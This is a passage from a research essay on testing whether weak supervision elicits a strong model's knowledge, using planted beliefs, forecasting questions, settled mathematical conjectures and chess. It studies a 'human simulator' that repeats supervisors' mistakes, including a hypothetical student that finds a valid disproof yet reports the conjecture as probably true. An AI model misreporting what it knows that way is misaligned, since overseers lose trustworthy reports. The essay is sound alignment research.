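The third row is the decisive one. With 100 test crops, an optimist might expect a score above 80% and a pessimist one below 20%. Sampling error would be about 4 points, so these results would be easy to tell apart. A score near 50% would suggest that the student was guessing and support neither side. Asking the model the same questions before step 4 would show whether the weak labels had elicited its knowledge or suppressed it.

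Another version would use labels only for crops that people are right about, so that the labels contain no mistakes, as in the SmartVault. If the student then repeated popular beliefs about the test crops, better labelling could not fix the problem.

The main practical doubt is whether a model can absorb this many beliefs at once, because Slocum and colleagues usually planted one at a time. Claims about invented crops don't contradict anything in the model's earlier training, so planting them should take fewer documents. Using equal numbers of documents for true and false beliefs would keep the student from telling them apart by the traces that training leaves.

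If the student repeated the gardeners' mistakes, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists, because this test is relatively easy. Planting depth is a simple idea, the logs contain plenty of evidence, and at most a few thousand documents support the popular belief. Success would be weaker evidence, because far more text supports real misconceptions and a superhuman model's knowledge may be much harder to put into human terms. The student would still have to correct errors that people really hold, such as a medical consensus just before a review overturned it.

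## Forecasting questions that resolve after training

Forecasting questions let researchers test a model on mistakes people actually make, before anyone knows which beliefs are mistaken. In August 2026, nobody knew whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates in September, so no supervisor could label that question reliably and no training text contained the answer. The bank then raised rates, which settled the question regardless of what anyone had thought. Any question still open when developers finish collecting a model's training text therefore meets two of the five conditions for a good test: its answer doesn't depend on human judgement and isn't in the training text.

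A forecasting question can be about something that has already happened, as long as the answer has not yet been published. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, to be answered as of 1 July 2026, about whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of that year would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was over by then, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August. A question could also be about the unpublished result of a scientific experiment.

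Such questions also have existing human forecasts that can serve as supervision. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a crowd forecast of about 70%. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks its users for probabilities directly. These crowds are well informed but sometimes confidently wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

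Researchers usually measure a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the Norwegian rate rise an 80% chance would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

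If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true chance is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. The first term comes from luck, and skill can't reduce it. When the true chance is 80%, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.16, and one who forecasts 100% averages 0.20, so differences in skill are small compared with the luck in any single question.

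### The full experiment

A weak-to-strong experiment on forecasts would train one copy of a model on what the crowd believed and another on what happened.

1. Choose a model and collect questions that opened after its training text ended. For each one, record the crowd's forecast and the news available at that moment.
2. Train the strong student to match the crowd's forecasts. It sees each question and the news, but no outcomes, and its prompt never includes the crowd's forecast.
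3. Train a second copy on the outcomes of the same questions, with the same news. This copy provides the strong ceiling.
4. Keep a third copy untrained, to show whether the crowd's forecasts drew out any ability or suppressed it.
5. Ask all three copies about events that are still in the future, record the crowd's forecasts at the same time, and wait.

PGR works unchanged with Brier scores, even though lower scores are better.

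The most telling questions are those on which the crowd was confident and wrong, but experimenters should choose questions before the outcomes are known, because picking out the crowd's misses afterwards favors a student that is merely less confident. Suppose a crowd gives 100 events a 90% chance each and 90 of them happen, exactly as many as it predicted. On the 10 that didn't happen, a student that gave every event 60% would have a Brier score of 0.36, against the crowd's 0.81 (lower is better). Over all 100 questions, the student would score 0.18 and the crowd 0.09. Experimenters could instead take every question on which the crowd is at least 90% sure and the student disagrees by 20 points or more, and then see whose probabilities come closer to how often the events happen.

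Beating the crowd on average would not be enough either. Prices in a market with few traders move around at random, and a student trained on thousands of them would smooth out the noise, which is equivalent to correcting slips. A misconception would be an error that recurs across many questions, for example if crowds regularly overrated the chance that governments meet their own deadlines. Experimenters could look for such patterns in older questions and score the student separately on new questions that fit them.

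The misfit inequality of Charikar and colleagues applies here because the Brier score is a squared error. If the inequality's assumptions hold, a student trained on the crowd's forecasts will beat the crowd by at least the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the crowd already makes the best possible use of the evidence, the student will do worse than the crowd by exactly that amount. For a student that differs from the crowd by 10 percentage points on every question, the Brier score would therefore be at least 0.01 better than the crowd's in the first case and 0.01 worse in the second.

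| Crowd-trained student | Outcome-trained copy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the crowd, including on its recurring errors | Beats the crowd | Weak supervision elicited foresight that the crowd lacked |
| Only matches the crowd | Beats the crowd | The student learned to imitate the crowd |
| Does not beat the crowd | Does not beat the crowd | Nothing, because there was no gap to recover |
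| Beats the crowd | Does not beat the crowd | Training on outcomes was too noisy to give a proper ceiling |

Several research groups have trained models on outcomes and at least one has trained them on prices, but no published study appears to have compared the two methods on later events in the way the test requires.

### Training on outcomes

Training models on the outcomes of events now works fairly well. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. They avoided yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time, and training then rewards that reasoning. After reinforcement learning on these questions, a model with eight billion parameters matched much larger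 commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. When the researchers left in questions that gave away their answers, training made the model worse at forecasting.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave only 0.239, so most of the gain did not come from averaging out noise. The researchers, who work for Lightning Rod Labs, did not use test results to decide when to stop training. But they did not report the Metaculus crowd's score on the same questions, so the result does not show whether the model knew anything the crowd did not.

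Some of the improvement from such training may have little to do with the outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on real labels with controls fine-tuned on randomised ones. On 2,300 questions, one 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.221 before training, 0.214 after training on randomised labels and 0.200 after training on real ones. Roughly a third of its improvement needed no information about what had happened. A second model of the same size gained nothing from the randomised labels. The full experiment would need a similar control, trained on the crowd's forecasts shuffled among the questions.

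A more recent paper, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), also compares its model with the crowd. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for its own evidence. On 265 later questions, it scored 0.254 (lower is better), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market 0.232.

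Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the models. When they made it available, every model's score moved close to the market's, and none reliably beat it. Access to the price improved scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as any training did. If a student could look up its supervisor's answer at test time, the experiment would be uninformative, as happened when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt.

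The ceiling was also too low. Without the price, the model trained on outcomes did much worse than the crowd, so there was no gap for a crowd-trained student to recover.

### Training on prices

A market price carries much more information than an outcome about how likely an event was, but the price may be wrong, while the outcome is always correct. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes using prices in place of outcomes as trading variance for bias, since traders may follow one another or share a mistake. Suppose a group of similar events each have a 70% chance of happening. A price that is off by 5 percentage points estimates that chance about as accurately as the average of 84 outcomes. With more outcomes, the average gets closer to 70%, but averaging more prices does not remove a bias they all share.

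Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. For a second, Levy replaced each answer with a weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. A third received rewards only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 examples, the model trained on correct answers was right about 75% of the time. The model trained on coin flips averaged about 65%, slightly worse than the model rewarded only for format, at about 67.5%.

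Levy then trained small models on real forecasts. Models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Those trained on prices from the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions improved quickly. Cross-entropy against the market price, where lower is better, fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.98 to 0.31 for one with three billion. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62.

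This does not show that a student can beat the prices it learned from, because Levy scored the students only by how closely they matched market prices. On that measure the price itself is the best possible forecast, and a student that corrected a real error in the market would have lost points. To find out whether any student beat the market, someone would have to score the students' forecasts against what later happened.

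The training on prices and the training on outcomes also used different questions and different sources of information, so the comparison between them was not clean. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that a known correction to the training method would have helped the outcome runs, and that leaving it out weakens those results. The successes with larger models and thousands of questions suggest that training on outcomes works, but slowly.

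*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market forecasts will struggle to surpass the market, and recommends training on outcomes as well. It describes an earlier method that used both, in which any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct if the market forecast was 60% and the event happened. This may produce better forecasters, but it would invalidate a weak-to-strong test because the direction of the adjustment reveals the outcome. The paper's warning matches what pessimists about weak supervision would predict, but the paper does not test it.

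Afifi and colleagues have already built most of what the missing run needs. Each of their questions has a market price and an outcome, and they released the data and software. An experimenter could reward a second copy of the model for matching the price instead of the outcome and leave everything else unchanged. However, Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with prices between 10% and 90%, so the experimenter would have to add back the ones on which the crowd was most confident.

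### Whether any model knows more than the crowd

The experiment needs a model that can forecast better than its supervisor. By late 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but there was little evidence that they could beat market prices.

ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

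The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human performance at one fixed time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

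Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals are ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer score is not significantly different from a tie (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that ended in September, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

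Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published methods, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages entrants, because the price they saw was ten days older. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to convincingly beating the price. Many entries also stayed very close to the older price. Without any price, ForecastBench's own baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time.

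Two newer benchmarks give different results for how models compare with the market. Wang and colleagues found six of eight models close to Polymarket, with the best three slightly ahead, but only 54 of their questions had a market price. In *ForecastGym*, by Tao, Li and Fan (2026), every model did worse than the market on 144 questions. The market scored 0.176 and the best of the ranked models 0.217, where lower is better. Most of the gap came from subjects such as album sales and film reviews, where traders had information that the models' searches missed. For one album that sold 61,000 copies in its first week, the searches found projections of at most 46,000, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

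*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* makes the clearest claim of an AI advantage. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, its system significantly beat a baseline that used crowd estimates where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere. Because this result combines both kinds of question, it doesn't establish that the system beat the crowd.

Models have usually done best where the crowd is unsure. The system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) beat the crowd, 0.199 to 0.246, when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, but lost to it on questions where the crowd was very confident. Dominus found a similar pattern in 2026. The evidence that models know better than the crowd is therefore weakest where the crowd is confident but wrong, and those cases matter most for the experiment.

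Experimenters could improve the test by using a weaker supervisor, training the student on forecasts from several ordinary volunteers per question instead of on market prices. Averaging the volunteers' forecasts would leave mainly the errors they share. If the market did better than the volunteers from public information, that would show there was knowledge to elicit beyond what the volunteers had.

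### Leaked answers

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers use events that have already happened and try to hide the answers from the model. This often fails. For example, a web page that previewed a football match may now contain the final score under its original date, and a search restricted to dates before the match will still return it.

Tao and colleagues measured the problem by saving search results while questions were open and repeating the searches after the events. Even with a date filter, one search service's later results practically gave away the outcome of 92% of the questions. A model scored 0.080 with the later results and 0.224 with the saved ones (lower is better). An experimenter who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was far better than any crowd.

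The safest way to prevent leaks is to save the evidence before the outcome exists. Wang and colleagues instead combine an archive of pages captured before the forecast date with live pages screened by a language model. The screening model is given neither the question nor its answer, so it cannot favour evidence for the correct answer. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from searching, which suggests that leaks in the live pages were not the main cause of the improvement.

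Knowledge from the model's own training is harder to remove. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023 and asked them about later events, some from before the models' training ended and some from after. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the events from before their training ended. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

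Harder questions do not seem to explain the remaining gap. DeepSeek-V3.2's training period included the last three months of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended before then. On the same questions about events in those months, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither could have read about. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak. More than 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues checked did not mention later events, and the models trained to reason at length mentioned them least but had the largest remaining gaps.

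The full experiment therefore needs a model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, ended before the test events, rather than a model instructed to forget them.

### How many questions the test needs

Even with no leaks, luck can hide a real difference or create a false one. The number of independent questions needed to compare two forecasters is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

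If the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the real average difference is 0.02, the test needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)², or 441 questions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Both forecasters should answer the same questions. Individual Brier scores in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* had a standard deviation of about 0.22. With that much variation, comparing forecasters on separate sets of questions would take about 1,900 questions per set.

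Most existing comparisons are too small to detect modest differences. Under the same assumptions, the 54 market questions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 0.057 or more, and the 265 questions in Afifi and colleagues' test could detect differences of about 0.026 or more. Confirming their model's lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 would take about 44,000 questions.

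The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasts on ten questions about the same election can all be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than forecasts on ten independent questions. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 2.2 times as many questions, or about 970. Tao and colleagues deal with this by keeping at most one question per event.

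Repeated attempts can also produce false success. If experimenters train 20 versions of a student that are no better than the crowd, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Superforecasters raised the same concern about ForecastBench in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Experimenters should therefore choose one student before the test events resolve.

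### Consistency as an early check

Consistency checks give some information before the questions resolve. A forecaster's answers to related questions have to obey the laws of probability. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%, and an event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. Similar checks can detect when a chess engine evaluates equivalent positions differently.

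Inconsistent forecasts cannot all be correct. If a model gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it will not, the two add up to 115%, so at least one must be off by 7.5 percentage points or more. Experimenters could run such checks on a student as soon as its training finished. If training on the crowd's forecasts had made its answers less consistent than those of the untrained copy, they would have an early warning.

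But a model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If it gives the ceasefire a 90% chance of holding and a 10% chance of failing, those answers are consistent whether or not the ceasefire lasts a week. A human simulator that copied a consistent crowd would also pass. Chandak and colleagues found that training on outcomes made forecasts both more accurate and more consistent, but consistency is still not a substitute for accuracy. Levy points out that forecasters can game consistency scores.

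### What success would show

Pessimists could reply that human text teaches the skill of forecasting even when it does not contain the answers. Models are trained on text about how often incumbents win elections, how central banks respond to inflation and how good forecasters combine such facts. The evidence for each question also comes from news that people wrote.

The results from *ForecastGym* support part of this objection. All of its models did better than answering 50% every time when they were given news, but none did without it. The models had no hidden facts about the future. If weak supervision elicited anything from such a model, it would be an ability to weigh human evidence, probably by methods that people also use.

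Success would still rule out the narrowest version of the pessimistic reading, in which weak supervision works only when someone has already written the answer down. It would also address imitation salience, because models have read so much about what people expect to happen that they have had plenty of practice at predicting a crowd's views. That practice may be hard to overcome. In one case Wang and colleagues examined, published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening sales. The models repeated the consensus and treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely.

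Success on these questions would be much weaker evidence about knowledge that people cannot easily express. People can easily understand a question such as "Will the bank raise rates?", and a good forecaster can explain the answer afterwards. Christiano and colleagues describe a worst case in which no person could follow the system's reasons.

Questions that people have had less practice answering would make the test harder to pass by imitation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a remaining challenge for AI as conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Prediction markets have rarely included such questions, so models have seen fewer human answers to copy. But experimenters can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so they would need many more questions.

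Suppose a crowd-trained student had a 70% chance of beating the crowd's recurring errors if the optimistic reading is right, and a 40% chance if the pessimistic one is. The second figure is that high because many pessimists would accept that forecasting is a human skill. Someone who started at even odds would then be about 64% confident in the optimistic reading after a success. After a failure, they would be about 67% confident in the pessimistic reading, provided that the copy trained on outcomes had shown that the model could do better.

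## Open questions in science and mathematics that are later settled

A mathematical conjecture is already true or false, whereas a central bank's next decision depends partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster will sometimes be wrong about it. For a conjecture, q in the formula for the expected Brier score is therefore 0 or 1, and the part that comes from luck, q(1 − q), is zero. A model that worked out every answer would score 0, while supervisors who answered 50% each time would score 0.25. A gap that wide could be detected with far fewer questions than a forecasting test needs.

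Scientific experiments fall in between. Whether a drug slows a disease is a fact about the drug, but a small trial can give the wrong answer by chance.

Mathematics also weakens one of the pessimists' replies to the forecasting test, that models only weigh evidence people have gathered and written up. A model can in principle settle a conjecture by reasoning alone, although it will have learned to write proofs from human ones.

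### Predicting discoveries

Weak supervision can't draw out foresight about science that a model doesn't have. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using a benchmark called CUSP. The benchmark covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. Depending on the question, a model must predict whether anyone will achieve a result by a given date, pick from four options the approach that will work, design an approach, or predict when the result will appear.

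On events after their training ended, the six models did best at picking the approach that worked from a list of options. GPT-5.4, the newest model, was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to design an approach without seeing any options, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the one that worked. All six models answered close to 50% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. They also predicted later dates for results than the actual ones, with median errors from four months to more than two years.

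The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it looks. The "yes" questions describe published successes, and the "no" questions are the same claims with a detail changed. One pair is about a thin film that blocks electromagnetic interference. The correct answer is "yes" for about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre and "no" for 75. Another "no" question adds a particle size that the paper's abstract never mentions, so the abstract doesn't show that the claim is false. GPT-5.4 scored only about 60% on the yes-or-no questions even when it could search the web with no date limit. The same searches raised its score for picking the approach to about 96%, so it had apparently found many of the papers but still missed the altered details.

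The answers also depend on whether someone publishes the result in time, not just on whether the claim is true. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim about opioid drugs in mice, partly because such a specific finding seemed unlikely to appear by December 2025. That is a sensible reason to doubt the date, but it has no bearing on the drugs' effects, which are what a test of elicitation should cover.

Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 events in AI research, giving both the same background material. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. Many of the events had already happened when people answered, though the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison doesn't show whether current models know more than experts.

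CUSP includes a "Time Capsule" of questions that nobody could answer when the models made their predictions. Examples include the highest superconducting temperature reported by December 2027 and global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027. At least one question has since been settled. The models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use computers, would rise from its April 2026 level of 79.6% to 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. An elicitation test also has to record predictions in advance, but most of these examples depend on what people will do, so they are closer to forecasts of world events than to questions with fixed answers.

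### Predicting unpublished results

Models have done better when they only have to choose between two possible findings. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which presents two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. A model's choice was the version with lower perplexity, which is roughly the one it predicted better. The models chose correctly more often than the neuroscientists, and both groups were right more often when they were more confident.

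A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on reversed text also scored very well. It concludes that language models learn patterns whether or not the text has the structure of human language. A high score therefore doesn't require anything like a neuroscientist's reasoning, and some of the patterns might be about how abstracts are usually written rather than how brains work.

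Perplexity is useful for testing elicitation because it shows what a model expects without asking it a question. Experimenters could train a student on the neuroscientists' choices, then test it on new pairs where most neuroscientists chose the altered finding but the original model had lower perplexity on the real one. If the student also chose the altered findings, weak supervision would have failed to elicit correct expectations that the model already had.

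Models can also predict some results in AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that judges which of two research ideas will do better in experiments. The researchers had 6,000 pairs for training and tested the system on pairs published after the base model's cutoff. In language-processing research, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time. It also scored 63.6% on new, unpublished ideas, so leakage is unlikely to explain its accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results can match or beat frontier models at this kind of comparison.

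Experimenters would make a strong ceiling by training on known results, and these scores suggest that the ceiling can be well above the experts' performance. But these experts did no better than chance, so a student trained on their choices might learn nothing, or might learn which ideas researchers find appealing.

### A proof does not need a trustworthy model

AI systems have begun to answer mathematical questions that no person had answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

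Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems with one attempt and $300 per problem, while four other models solved none under the same limits. Astra solved three more in extra attempts, most of which had larger budgets. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 solved problems, with many of the solutions coming from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released that month.

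These successes are not evidence that weak supervision works. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how the model answers questions, so it would give the same result for the same proof whether a human simulator or a direct translator wrote it. People don't have to trust the model, but they still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one formally verified, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

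A proof written in ordinary language is closer to a report, because people have to judge whether it is right and may miss a mistake that looks convincing. Formalising it can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

OpenAI had outside mathematicians check that disproof. The conjecture was long-standing, so a model might repeat a human mistake about it. Suppose that, before the disproof existed, experimenters had trained a copy of the model on mathematicians' opinions and asked it how likely the conjecture was to be true. If that copy had answered 90% and another copy had then disproved the conjecture, that would have been good evidence that the training failed to elicit what the model could work out.

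Asking a model about a result after the fact is much less informative. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in the release, and the model called the result "a serious hallucination". But a different model had produced it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's response may have been justified.

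### A test with sealed answers

Waiting for a proof could take decades, but sometimes a few people already know the answer. First Proof challenged AI systems with ten research problems that the people who posed them had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years. The challenge asked for written proofs, and experts later rejected one attempt in which OpenAI had been confident, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. An elicitation test could use similar problems but ask for a probability instead of a proof.

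1. Collect yes-or-no questions from researchers who have finished an experiment or proof but haven't published it, and deposit their answers with a third party. Add conjectures that are still open. State half of the questions in the negative, so that "yes" doesn't always mean agreeing with the conjecture.
2. Ask several experts who don't know the answers to give a probability for each question.
3. As in the forecasting test, train the strong student on the experts' probabilities for some of the questions, and train a second copy, the strong ceiling, on the correct answers to similar questions settled since the model's cutoff. Leave a third copy untrained.
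4. Record the probabilities that all three copies give for the remaining questions. Then open the sealed answers and wait for proofs of the rest.

OpenAI's release could supply some of the training questions for the ceiling, provided the model's own training ended before October 2026. If each of the release's 372 groups of related papers has one main result, about 150 of those results have Lean proofs, though not all of them would make good yes-or-no questions. Such a small set might be enough to elicit what a model knows, and it has the advantage that it would probably teach the model little mathematics.

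The questions would also be a demanding test of imitation salience, because mathematicians often write about which conjectures they expect to be true, and they are sometimes wrong. According to Infobae, several mathematicians said that some of the questions OpenAI's model answered were very specific or went against what experts believed.

Consistency checks also work here, before anyone has a proof. For example, one problem in Epoch AI's set is to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each, so a student's three probabilities should add up to 100%.

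The answer to a question listed as open may still be in the training text. GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten Erdős problems, and an OpenAI manager announced them in October 2025 as solutions to unsolved problems (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had missed those papers. A partial answer in the literature can also help a model. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in a later OpenAI paper used recent human ideas without properly citing them. Experimenters should therefore search for both published answers and the main steps towards them.

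### Ignorance or failed elicitation

If the student agrees with experts who turn out to be wrong, it may have copied them or may not have known the right answer. The other two copies can help tell these cases apart. After recording all the probabilities, experimenters could ask the untrained copy to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The table applies to questions where the experts were wrong.

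| Evidence of what the model can do | Student's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained copy proves the experts wrong | Agrees with the experts | Elicitation failed |
| The untrained copy proves the experts wrong | Disagrees with the experts | The student kept or gained access to what the model could work out |
| No proof, but the ceiling does well on similar questions | Agrees with the experts | Elicitation probably failed |
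| No proof, and the ceiling does no better than the experts | Agrees with the experts | Unclear, because the model may not know |

One failed proof attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Astra disproved one Erdős problem in all six of its attempts but proved another in only one of three. A model might also correctly predict that a conjecture is false without being able to disprove it.

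The student also needs as much time to think as the untrained copy. In the benchmark run, Astra's two solutions took about 15 and 16 hours of working time. A wrong answer given in a few seconds would show only that the model hadn't worked out the problem. If the student had the same 15 hours, found a valid disproof and still reported that the conjecture was probably true, that would be very strong evidence that it was a human simulator.

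Outside researchers cannot yet run this test on the model behind OpenAI's release because the company hasn't made it available. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

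### Which questions get settled

The questions that researchers settle are not typical of open questions, and this can make a student look better than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 open conjectures are true and experts give each one an 80% chance. Across all 100, the experts' Brier score is 0.16, while a student that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Now suppose counterexamples are easier to find than proofs. Within two years, mathematicians disprove half of the false conjectures (10) and prove a tenth of the true ones (8). On these 18 questions, the experts score 0.37 and the student still scores 0.25, so the student appears to have beaten its supervisors even though it knows no mathematics.

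Separate scores for true and false conjectures would expose this. The experts would score 0.04 on the true ones and 0.64 on the false, while the student would score 0.25 on both. A student that had learned something about mathematics should be able to tell the two groups apart. The strong ceiling needs the same check, because training on settled questions could teach it that settled conjectures are usually false. Astra's three proofs and two disproofs are too few to show whether real questions have such a bias.

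Sealed answers only partly solve the problem, because researchers can contribute only questions they managed to answer. Published science has a similar bias. CUSP's "yes" questions come from successes, and its altered claims are a poor substitute for failed experiments. Researchers could reduce the bias by contributing every experiment they finish during a fixed period, including the disappointing ones.

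Questions settled by AI are also skewed towards those that AI systems find easy. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even if each of the 372 groups of papers answered a separate problem, they would cover only about 9% of the total. A student could do much better on those problems than on the rest. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Experimenters could then record a student's probabilities for those problems now and score the probabilities as mathematicians settle the problems.

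## Systems that already exceed humans in one domain

Researchers can study superhuman knowledge in chess without waiting for anyone to settle an open question. Programs already play far better than any person, and computers have worked out the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Some of the strongest programs learned without human text, so their knowledge can't come from pretraining leakage.

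### Knowledge without human text

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the game's result, and the improved network plays the next games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program of the same kind, so outside researchers can study its network. The language models that Burns and colleagues tested on chess puzzles, by contrast, had chess games in their pretraining data.

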